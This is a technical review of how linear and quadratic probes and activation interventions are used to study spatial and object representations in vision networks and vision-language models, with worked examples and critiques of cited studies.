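It would be clearer to reserve "middle" for roughly the middle third of the network and to call layers 40 and 47 of 50 "late". Even then, layers at the same relative depth may not be at the same stage of processing. Layer 6 of a 12-layer transformer and layer 25 of a 50-layer one are both halfway through, but by layer 25 the image has passed through about four times as many blocks that can combine information from different patches.

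The comparison is even harder for convolutional networks. In ResNet-50, block 8 of 16 is halfway by count, but it is the first block of stage 3, where the grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles. The end of stage 3, often the second-to-last place researchers probe, is 81% of the way through. A vision transformer's layers are easier to compare because it usually keeps the same number of tokens and the same vector length throughout. For either architecture, it helps to report the total number of blocks as well as the number of the block probed.

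## Does each property have its own direction in the representation?

A successful linear probe shows only that some weighted sum of the activations predicts a property, not that the property has its own direction. The property may change the activations differently for different objects, or along a direction that it shares with other properties. Measurements suggest that properties such as object identity and viewpoint change the activations in partly separate directions, and that these directions are more separate in trained networks than in untrained ones. No direction in the activations of a single patch can express a relation between two patches.

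### Readable, along one direction, and independent

A linear probe can decode a property even if the property doesn't vary along a single direction. When a property does vary along a single direction, that direction may not be independent of other properties. Both cases can occur in a representation with only two channels.

Let p be +1 if an object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Suppose a layer's two channels contain (p, 0) when the object is a microwave and (0, p) when it is a refrigerator. The channels sum to p, so a linear probe can read position perfectly. But moving the object changes only the first channel for a microwave and only the second for a refrigerator, so position has no single direction. A probe trained only on microwaves would read the first channel, which is 0 for every refrigerator, so it couldn't tell which side a refrigerator is on.

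In a different layer, suppose that moving any object to the left shifts the activations along (1, 0), and enlarging it shifts them along (1, 1). Position and size each have their own direction, and linear probes can read both. The first channel minus the second gives position, and the second channel gives size. But the directions aren't orthogonal, so enlarging an object also raises the first channel, and a probe that reads only that channel can't distinguish a larger object from one farther to the left.

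Some properties can't lie along one direction. A heading of 359 degrees is almost the same as a heading of 1 degree, so a layer that gives similar headings similar representations has to arrange them in a loop, which takes at least two dimensions. A linear probe for the angle will fail near the jump from 359 to 0, but separate probes for its sine and cosine can succeed.

| Claim | How to test it |
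|---|---|
| The property is linearly accessible | Score a probe on new images and compare it with controls |
| It varies along one direction | Change only this property in many images and compare the directions in which the activations move |
| The direction is independent of other properties | Change the other properties and measure how far the activations move along it |

### Why the weights are not the direction

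A probe's weights can be a badly misleading guide to the direction in which a network represents a property, though researchers often treat them as that direction. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why. The paper is about brain recordings, but its argument holds for any linear probe.

Let s be a signal, such as how much of a bottle is visible, and let n be something independent of it, such as the photograph's brightness. Suppose one channel's activation is x₁ = s + n and another's is x₂ = n. To recover s, the probe has to subtract the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no information about the bottle. When s changes and n stays the same, the activations move only along (1, 0).

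A linear classifier can give the largest weight to a channel without signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because this cancels much of the noise. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and the second has 0.04, while the weighted sum reaches 0.92.

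To get from the weights w to the direction a, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. For a single probe,

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where the denominator is the variance of the probe's output. In the bottle example, write S for the variance of s and N for the variance of n. The first channel then has variance S + N, the second has variance N, and their covariance is N, so

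Σw = ((S + N) − N, N − N) = (S, 0)

The denominator is S, so a = (1, 0), as it should be. Each entry of a is how much a channel rises, on average, when the probe's output rises by one. Haufe and colleagues call w the filter and a the pattern. They note that w and a point the same way if all channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. The channels of a vision network are unlikely to be uncorrelated either.

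A pattern can also be misleading, because it includes whatever tends to change with the property. In the earlier collection, half the images show kitchens and most microwaves are in kitchens. Suppose one channel is 1 when there is a microwave and another is 1 when the scene is a kitchen. A microwave probe needs only the first channel, so its weights (1, 0) happen to match the true direction. Its pattern is (1, 0.68). The second entry is 0.68 because 97% of the images with a microwave show a kitchen, compared with 29% of those without.

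Correcting several probes together solves this problem for properties that have labels. If the columns of W are the weights of the microwave probe and a kitchen probe, the patterns are the columns of

A = ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹

and the microwave's column is (1, 0) again. Unlabelled properties can still distort the result, so a balanced image set is better where one is available. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), which tries to separate the directions of correlated concepts in trained networks, also starts from patterns instead of classifier weights.

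### How far the weights stray in vision networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared weights and patterns in networks where they could measure the true direction. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, or changed one part of a computer-generated bird. For each image, they subtracted the activations without the change from the activations with it. They measured how closely the weights of a linear support vector machine and the pattern each aligned with these differences.

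In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern agreed better with the true differences than the weights did, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. Rescaling the channels changed how well the weights agreed with the true differences, but not how well the pattern did.

The pattern did better partly because of how the test defines the true direction. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the difference between the two groups' average activations. If the groups are otherwise alike, this should be close to the average of the single-image differences that serve as the true direction. The experiment is more informative about the weights, which pointed in a different direction even though they classified better.

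The distinction matters whenever a study compares probes by the angle between their weights. In the driving study by Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, the probes for pedestrians and barrels had similar weights. This could mean that the two kinds of object change the activations in a similar way, or that both probes have to cancel the same variation between streets. Comparing the patterns as well would help distinguish these explanations.

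### Factorisation

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure how far different properties of a scene vary in separate parts of activation space, which they call factorisation. They change one property at a time, such as the background, and record how the activations vary. They also find the directions that contain most of the variance caused by the other properties. The factorisation of the property is then

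F = 1 − V_shared / V

where V is all the variance that the property causes and V_shared is the part of it that lies within the other properties' directions. Suppose that changing an object's identity moves the activations only along the first channel, and moving the object shifts them along (1, 3). One tenth of the variance caused by position is then in the first channel, since 1² is a tenth of 1² + 3², and F is 0.9.

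Factorisation differs from invariance, which is high when a property changes the activations very little compared with other properties. In the example of why middle layers can do better, the middle layer contains c + p and c − p, where c is the object's class and p its position, and the last layer contains 5c + 0.1p and 5c − 0.1p. In both layers, class varies along (1, 1) and position along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), so F is 1. But the last layer is far more invariant to position.

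Lindsey and Issa made 4,000 images from 100 base scenes by varying the object's pose, the background, the lighting or the camera's viewpoint. They used these images to compare the final layers of networks trained with or without labels to those of an untrained ResNet-50. The untrained network is a necessary baseline because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so factorisation can be fairly high even without training.

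Factorisation was higher in the trained networks for all four properties. Invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint. Training thus seems to have made information about pose and viewpoint more separate from the rest without suppressing it. This fits the results in which probes decoded an object's position from deep layers.

Lindsey and Issa found a similar trend in macaque monkeys. Object identity was more factorised from the other properties in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier area, and invariance was also higher. They then rotated the average responses to the different objects so that the differences between objects overlapped more with the variation within each object. The rotation left average firing rates and invariance unchanged, yet a classifier became much worse at identifying the objects. Because they altered recorded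 responses and not the brain itself, the result shows what helps a linear readout, but not how the monkey recognises objects.

More factorised networks also tended to be better at predicting neural responses and behaviour in monkeys and humans, across 12 datasets. Networks that were more invariant to pose and viewpoint did not tend to predict them better. These are correlations across models, so other differences between the networks could contribute to them.

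In a simulation in the same study, Lindsey and Issa represented two yes-or-no properties in a ten-dimensional space and gradually made their directions less perpendicular. The classes remained linearly separable throughout, but a classifier trained on only a few examples did worse as the overlap grew. A probe trained on thousands of images can learn to compensate for the overlap, so a high probe score does not rule out overlapping directions.

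### Does a probe still work when something else changes?

Training a probe on some objects and testing it on others is the most direct way to check whether a property has the same direction for all of them. In the results on objects and their surroundings, pedestrian probes trained on simulated streets mostly worked on real photographs, but the direction from two objects to three often did not work when applied to a different kind of picture.

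Unlike these transfer tests, the measure that Khajuria and colleagues call entanglement concerns tokens rather than directions. It is a probe's accuracy at identifying the primary object from the secondary object's tokens, divided by its accuracy from the primary object's own tokens. At the last layer of BLIP, this is 0.85 / 0.92, or about 0.92. But information about a microwave could spread to a cup's tokens and still have its own direction there, perpendicular to the direction for cups. Guessing would also produce a fairly high score of 0.50 / 0.92, or about 0.54.

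In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) examined whether vision-language models keep an object's position separate from its appearance. They rendered short videos of simple coloured shapes on a floor. For 50 scenes, they also made one version with the objects' colours swapped and another with their positions swapped. They asked the same questions about every version. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model, changed its answer.

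| Question | Colours exchanged | Positions exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Wang and Gao conclude that the model relies heavily on colour. They expect a model that uses position to keep all its answers when only the colours change. But the questions identify objects by colour. One asks whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube is closer to the magenta cube. After the colours are exchanged, the magenta cube may be in a different place, or there may be no magenta cube, so the correct answer can change. Even a model that located every object perfectly would change some of its answers. Rewriting the questions to match the new colours would avoid this problem.

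Exchanging positions at random should reverse many of the correct answers about left and right, but only 7.3% of the model's answers changed. The model seems to give much the same answer wherever the objects are, so the low percentages in the second row don't show that it is robust.

The colour-swap experiment also tests the model's answers, not whether a probe transfers. A direct test would fit a position probe on the original videos and apply it unchanged to the recoloured ones. This requires a probe that works, and the ones Wang and Gao report for layer 17 are poor. The probe for an object's x-coordinate does slightly worse than predicting the average every time. The probe for its z-coordinate explains 28% of the variance, but z is the object's height above the floor, which depends only on its size in these scenes, so the probe may be reading size rather than location.

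Wang and Gao also estimate that, at this layer, colour accounts for 11.9% of the activations' total size (the sum of their squares) and position for only 0.085%. The figure for position is probably too low, because they took the position directions from regression weights, which needn't be the directions along which position varies, and then removed any overlap with the colour directions.

They also averaged the activations of each kind of object, such as red cubes, over many scenes, which keeps what all red cubes have in common and cancels most of the effect of position. When they removed the directions in which these averages differ, nearby objects had more similar activations, most clearly in the model's middle layers. This is their most useful evidence about separate directions, because it shows that some information about layout lies outside the directions for colour and shape.

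### A property of two patches

Whether two patches belong to the same object depends on both patches, so neither patch alone can have a direction for it. Li and colleagues decoded this property from pairs of patch tokens. On DINOv2-Large, their quadratic probe was 90.2% accurate, making 64% fewer errors than always answering "different" would. On MAE, it made only 14% fewer. Their linear probe was clearly less accurate than the quadratic one on DINOv2-Large from the middle layers onward.

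The linear probe scores each of the two patches and adds the scores. Suppose an image contains two chairs, and a patch scores +1 if it is on the first chair and −1 if it is on the second.

| Patches | Scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the first chair | +1, +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the second chair | −1, −1 | −2 | 1 |
| One on each chair | +1, −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum for different chairs lies between the two sums for the same chair, so no single cut-off can separate "same" from "different". Choosing other scores doesn't help, for the same reason that a probe on signed differences couldn't match cups to tables. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them does separate the two cases.

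A linear probe can beat the baseline without comparing the patches. For example, two patches of sky are usually part of the same region, so giving sky-like patches a high score would improve the probe's accuracy.

### What a quadratic probe can learn by itself

The quadratic probe of Li and colleagues computes xᵀWy + b. It multiplies each activation from the first patch by each activation from the second and takes a weighted sum of the products, so it is linear in the products but not in the activations. With 1,024 activations per patch and a symmetric matrix W, it has 524,800 free weights, compared with 1,024 for the linear probe. This greater flexibility makes a high score harder to interpret, as Hewitt and Liang showed with their control task.

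This probe probably still reveals something about the encoder. It applies only a linear map to each patch and then compares the results, so a high score means that patches of the same object are similar in some linear part of the activation space. The weak result on MAE shows that the probe can't create this similarity in just any vision transformer. Li and colleagues also tried a simple cut-off on the distance between two patches' activations, which reached 77.2%, so general similarity between patches doesn't fully explain the probe's 90.2%.

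Self-attention also compares patches by multiplying linear projections of them, so the next layer could use the same information, but the evidence that it does is weaker. A probe that used the next layer's own projections did worse than the trained quadratic probe. In the middle layers, the correlation between the probe's scores and the attention weights was only 0.16 to 0.20. Li and colleagues point out that attention has many functions besides grouping patches, which could explain the low correlation. But even this correlation could arise because patches that look alike score high on both measures.

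The probe might also succeed by combining object class with position. One group of products can measure whether two patches have the same class, and another whether they are close together. Adding the two would identify many pairs correctly, even if the encoder had no separate representation of which object a patch belongs to. Position alone can't explain the result, because MAE receives position embeddings too. A good control would be a quadratic probe given only each patch's predicted class and coordinates.

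This explanation fits a test by Li and colleagues, who used an image with two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. The probe separated the cars best in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large and increasingly treated them as one object in later layers. A linear probe for a patch's coordinates also became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues prove that self-attention can distinguish two identical patches only through their position embeddings, so the encoder needs position to tell identical cars apart. They suggest that it uses position to group patches and then discards it. But if the probe relies on position, it would also fail on identical cars when position becomes harder to read.

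The probe's result on a photograph of deer is harder to explain by class and position alone. At layer 18, the probe told overlapping deer apart and matched separate visible regions of the same animal. But this is one selected image, and accuracy measured on many such images would be more convincing.

### Shuffling the binding information

Li and colleagues then computed the part of each patch token that their probe uses, which they call the token's binding vector, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image and retrained linear classifiers on the altered activations for semantic segmentation, which labels by class, and instance segmentation, which must also separate objects of the same class. They also measured the loss that DINO training minimises.

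| Binding vectors shuffled | Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | Instance segmentation (mIoU) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Complete shuffling lowers the score by 20% on instance segmentation and by 11% on semantic segmentation. Instance segmentation requires telling objects apart, so its larger loss is consistent with the binding vectors containing information about individual objects. But semantic segmentation doesn't require such information, so its decline suggests that shuffling also damages information about object class.

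In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines to give all patches of an object the same average binding vector. The score on instance segmentation rose from 35.1% to 37.0%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the classifier has to predict those same outlines. On semantic segmentation, an equal mix of the old and average vectors raised the score to 44.9%, but full replacement lowered it to 43.6%.

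Shuffling also creates combinations of activations that the encoder never produces for a real image, which could raise the training loss regardless of what the vectors contain. Shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of the activations would show how much of the damage is specific to binding. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on these tasks.

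## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses a property, because the probe is not part of the network's computation. To find out, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Such interventions suggest that a scene classifier depends on channels that detect objects, and that an image generator places objects according to information a linear probe can read. In vision-language models, a probe can often read a spatial relation that has little influence on the answers.

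### Why decoding does not establish use

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the problem to training the network and the probe separately. The network first learns its own task, and the probe then learns to predict a different property from the network's activations. The probe's score depends only on those activations and the new labels, so it would be the same even if every later layer ignored the property.

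When a vision transformer classifies an image from its class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the result. Even if a probe can detect a refrigerator from these patch tokens, the classifier can no longer use that information. Information about the refrigerator may have influenced the class token in an earlier layer, but the probe can't show whether it did.

Networks can also retain properties that never helped with their task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on examples that all had the same value of a linguistic property. The property therefore couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. A vision network might similarly carry information about the camera's height as a by-product of detecting edges.

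A model sometimes fails to use information that its task requires, even when a probe can read it. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe identified an object's direction of motion, out of four options, with 99.8% accuracy from the vision encoder's output and 96.5% from the projector's. The video-language model still could not name the direction reliably, so the paper attributes the failure to its language model.

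### Removing a direction

To remove the probe's direction w from an activation vector x, the researcher computes

x′ = x − w(w · x) / (w · w)

and runs the remaining layers on x′. The quantity to measure is the network's own output, such as its accuracy on each scene category, rather than the probe's error, which the scene-depth ablation in ViT-B/16 measured.

The control is to remove several random directions, preferably ones along which the activations vary about as much as they do along w. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that random directions differ so widely in their effect that a single unlucky draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

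Removing the probe's direction may also leave copies of the property behind, in which case the effect on performance doesn't show whether the network needs the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two channels that both contain the label y. A probe that reads only the first has weights (1, 0), and removing its direction turns (y, y) into (0, y). If the later layers read the first channel, performance collapses even though the label is still available in the second. Performance stays the same if they read the second channel, even though the network depends on the label.

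Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the removal, a newly fitted probe regained its original accuracy in every case tested. On the bracket task, the removal still reduced the network's own accuracy by almost a third. In another network, removing one direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing every direction from which a probe could read the property eliminated almost all of it. Refitting the probe is therefore necessary before interpreting a drop in the network's accuracy, whether large or small.

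Removing the direction of the probe's weights can also damage other information. In the earlier bottle example, one channel contains s + n and the other n, where s is the bottle signal and n is brightness, so the probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both channels with n + s/2. The second channel, which contained only brightness, now also contains half of the bottle signal, so a later layer that reads brightness from it gets the wrong value.

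In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) dealt with copies of the information by repeating the removal. They fitted a probe, removed its directions and fitted another, until no probe did better than always giving the most common label. They applied this to the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicted words with about 94% accuracy before the removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
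|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase well, but removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words when it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, the removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. They suggest that earlier layers may use phrase boundaries and the last layer may not.

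Removing hundreds of directions also removes properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the part that predicts words. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%. But *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than the iterative method in two of three cases. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise.

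The direction for "microwave" probably overlaps with the one for "kitchen", so removing it could also change the scene category. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing a "cat" direction from selected DINOv2 patch tokens had a different side effect. A model's description changed from a cat on a couch to a person on a couch, although the intervention was meant only to remove the cat.

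### Adding a direction

An addition moves the activations along the probe's direction,

x′ = x + αw / ‖w‖

where α sets the strength. The researcher tries positive and negative values, measures how the output changes, and compares this with random directions of the same length.

The strength of the added vector is difficult to choose. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found that vectors of length 8 or less had a negligible effect on a model whose activations had lengths of 170 to 245. They therefore measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction and went no higher than four. At six standard deviations, the added vector was about 65% as long as the activation, which could produce combinations the network never encounters with real images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed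 strength by moving each token's component along one object's direction to another's.

The researcher should also fix the settings before the final test, to avoid trying different strengths on the test images until one works. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) chose a direction, layer and strength on synthetic images, then applied them unchanged to 440 object pairs in COCO photographs. The direction marks which object a question asks about and which one serves as the reference.

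*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) added position directions to, or subtracted them from, the activations of words naming objects in real photographs. This reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in a median of 64.6% of cases, clearly more often than a control intervention did. These directions therefore affect the model's answers.

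A network may respond to an added direction without using it to carry information from the image. Liao and colleagues tested this by replacing each photograph with a grey rectangle. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two-choice questions, where guessing is right half the time.

| Question | Probe accuracy | Answers with the photograph | Answers with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
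| Left or right? | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below? | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind? | 77% | 31% | 45% |

Strengthening the above–below signal raised accuracy from 59% to 79% with the photograph. The same intervention raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, so most of the gain can't have come from information about the objects in the photograph. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that the model already had the answer but wasn't using it. On "in front or behind", the model did worse with the photograph than without it, because it used the image but reversed the two answers. Liao and colleagues found similar patterns in most of the 14 models they tested.

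They explain the 94% by the model's habit of answering "above". This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant habit provides no information about which of the two answers is correct. The objects named in the question could provide it, since a lamp, for example, is more often above a table than below it. Fitting the probe on activations from the grey images would test this.

Where the effect is measured also matters. Wang and Gao added a position direction to an object's tokens and used the same probe to check whether the predicted position had moved. They describe this as evidence that the model uses the direction. But adding a vector along the direction a probe reads tends to move the probe's prediction even if the model doesn't use that direction, and they didn't measure the model's answers in this test.

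### Swapping activations between images

A swap copies activations from one image into the network's processing of another. If the copied part determines the answer, the network should output the first image's answer. Copying a whole layer would nearly always produce that result, so the researcher copies only some tokens, or only the component along the probe's direction. As controls, the researcher swaps random parts of the same size, and also swaps activations between images with the same value of the probed property.

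Swapping too few tokens can miss information the network uses. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model with questions about the order of coloured squares in images. Swapping only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the strips of background around the squares as well immediately switched the model's answer to the other colour. The first test alone would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't use the order encoded by the vision encoder.

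A swap can also change the output when the network doesn't normally use what the probe reads. Suppose a layer's first channel is +1 if a bottle is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, but this channel has no effect on later layers. The second channel is 0 for every real image, although any other value would affect later layers. A probe with weights (1, 1) reads position perfectly. Swapping the component along (1, 1) from a left image, (1, 0), into a right image, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes because the swap has made the second channel nonzero.

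Jiang notes that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2024. Testing a random direction may not reveal it, since most random directions barely affect the second channel. Comparing the altered activations with those that real images produce helps, as does swapping the channels separately.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed single channels from a VGG-16 trained on Places365. Removing a channel is the projection above with a weight of 1 for that channel and 0 for the rest. The network had no object labels in training, but channels in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes.

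The researchers found these matches by comparing the areas where each channel responded most strongly with outlines from a segmentation model. Some channels matched the outlines only loosely. The channel they identified as an aeroplane detector had an intersection over union of 9.0%, although its highest response separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

For each scene category, the researchers ranked all 512 channels by how much accuracy on the training images fell when that channel was set to zero. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on other images. The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

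| Channels set to zero | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance accuracy in the middle column is 50%, so removing 20 channels made the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, but it hardly affected overall accuracy. Across all 365 categories, removing the 20 most important channels for a category lowered accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already found that removing one channel can severely reduce accuracy on a single category with little effect on the average, so the effect should be measured for each category.

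The experiment is good evidence that each category depends on a few channels. It is weaker evidence that the objects themselves matter, because a channel that responds to snow may also respond to other bright surfaces. The comparison group was also chosen for having little effect, so removing random groups of 20 channels with similar activity would be a fairer control.

### Moving objects in an image generator

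Intervening on an image generator has a visible result. *Beyond Surface Statistics* probed Stable Diffusion, which generated each picture by removing noise in 15 steps. Its linear probes separated the main object from the background with an average overlap of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at most 0.30 when the network had random weights. For scene depth, the average error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for random weights. Other vision models produced the labels from the finished pictures.

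To test whether the generator uses this information, the researchers shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. In the first five steps only, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the generator's activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline. They then let the generator finish the picture from the same text prompt and starting noise.

| Edited property | Measure | Edited pictures | Original pictures |
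|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | Median overlap with the shifted outline | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Scene depth | Median error from the shifted depth map | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The edits moved objects towards the chosen places, so the generator's later computation responds to the directions the probes found. The study compared the results only with the unedited pictures, not with random changes of the same size. That control matters less here than in a removal experiment, because a random change is unlikely to move an object to a particular place. A more serious concern is that the adjustment can use any combination of activations that gives the intended probe output, including some the generator never produces on its own. The result therefore shows that these activations can control layout, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

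Bau and colleagues found similar effects in another kind of generator, trained on pictures of churches. Setting 20 "tree" channels to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating "door" channels replaced a window with a door but did not add a door in the sky, so the effect of these channels depends on the surrounding image.

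A newer study, *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), includes the random control. It removes or rotates the two directions that represent viewing direction in the image generator PixArt-α and compares the results with edits to random pairs of directions.

### Workers and excavators

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) asked two vision-language models whether a worker was dangerously close to an excavator. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by pasting the same worker near the machine in one copy of a scene and far from it in another. Zhou kept both images of each pair in the same part of the probe's data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the scene.

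| Near or far? | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| Balanced accuracy of the model's answers | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Far workers the model called a hazard | 74% | 100% |

Probes on Qwen also detected workers and excavators almost perfectly. These scores need some caution, because the photographs without an excavator came from a different collection than those showing both, and a probe could recognise the collection instead of the objects. Qwen's answers to direct questions confirmed the excavator in 98.2% of the edited images but the worker in only 61.7%.

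Both models used distance to some extent. The score for "hazard" was higher when the worker was near the excavator in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. But adding a worker far from the excavator raised this score more than then moving the worker close did (2.4 times as much in Qwen and 3.2 times as much in InternVL). Qwen reported a hazard in 11% of the scenes without a worker and 76% of those with a worker far away. Zhou concludes that the models respond mainly to a worker and an excavator appearing together.

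The interventions on Qwen give less information about how it uses the relation:

- Switching off the eight attention heads most associated with distance reduced the difference between near and far scores by 11%, while eight matched heads had almost no effect. But swapping the outputs of the first eight between near and far images did no more than swapping those of the control heads.
- Swapping the whole activation vector at the end of the prompt reversed the difference in late layers. This is close to swapping the answers themselves, because the model produces its answer from that vector.
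- Steering against a direction associated with false alarms changed the share of far workers correctly called safe by only 0.3 percentage points.

One correction did help. Zhou steered Qwen towards "safe" only when the relation probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then recognised 57.5% of the safe scenes while still detecting 77.5% of the hazards. If Zhou had only changed the threshold for "hazard", Qwen would have recognised 35.5% of the safe scenes at the same detection rate. The gain shows that the probe's information is useful, but not that Qwen can use it by itself, because the external probe decided when to steer.

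### What unused information is good for

A property can be worth probing even if the network ignores it. Belinkov points out that probes can show which information is easy to extract for another task. For example, someone who builds a distance estimator on a frozen encoder trains a new output layer, so it doesn't matter whether the encoder's original classifier used distance.

A monitor can rely on a probe even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. On Zhou's edited images, reading the relation probe would have given more accurate warnings than asking either model. But on 140 unedited photographs that all showed a worker and an excavator, Qwen's relation probe ranked a dangerous scene above a safe one only 52.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The workers pasted into the edited images stood alone and upright, while the real scenes had several workers, partly hidden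 people and varied viewpoints. A monitor that relies on a probe therefore needs testing on the kind of images it will receive.
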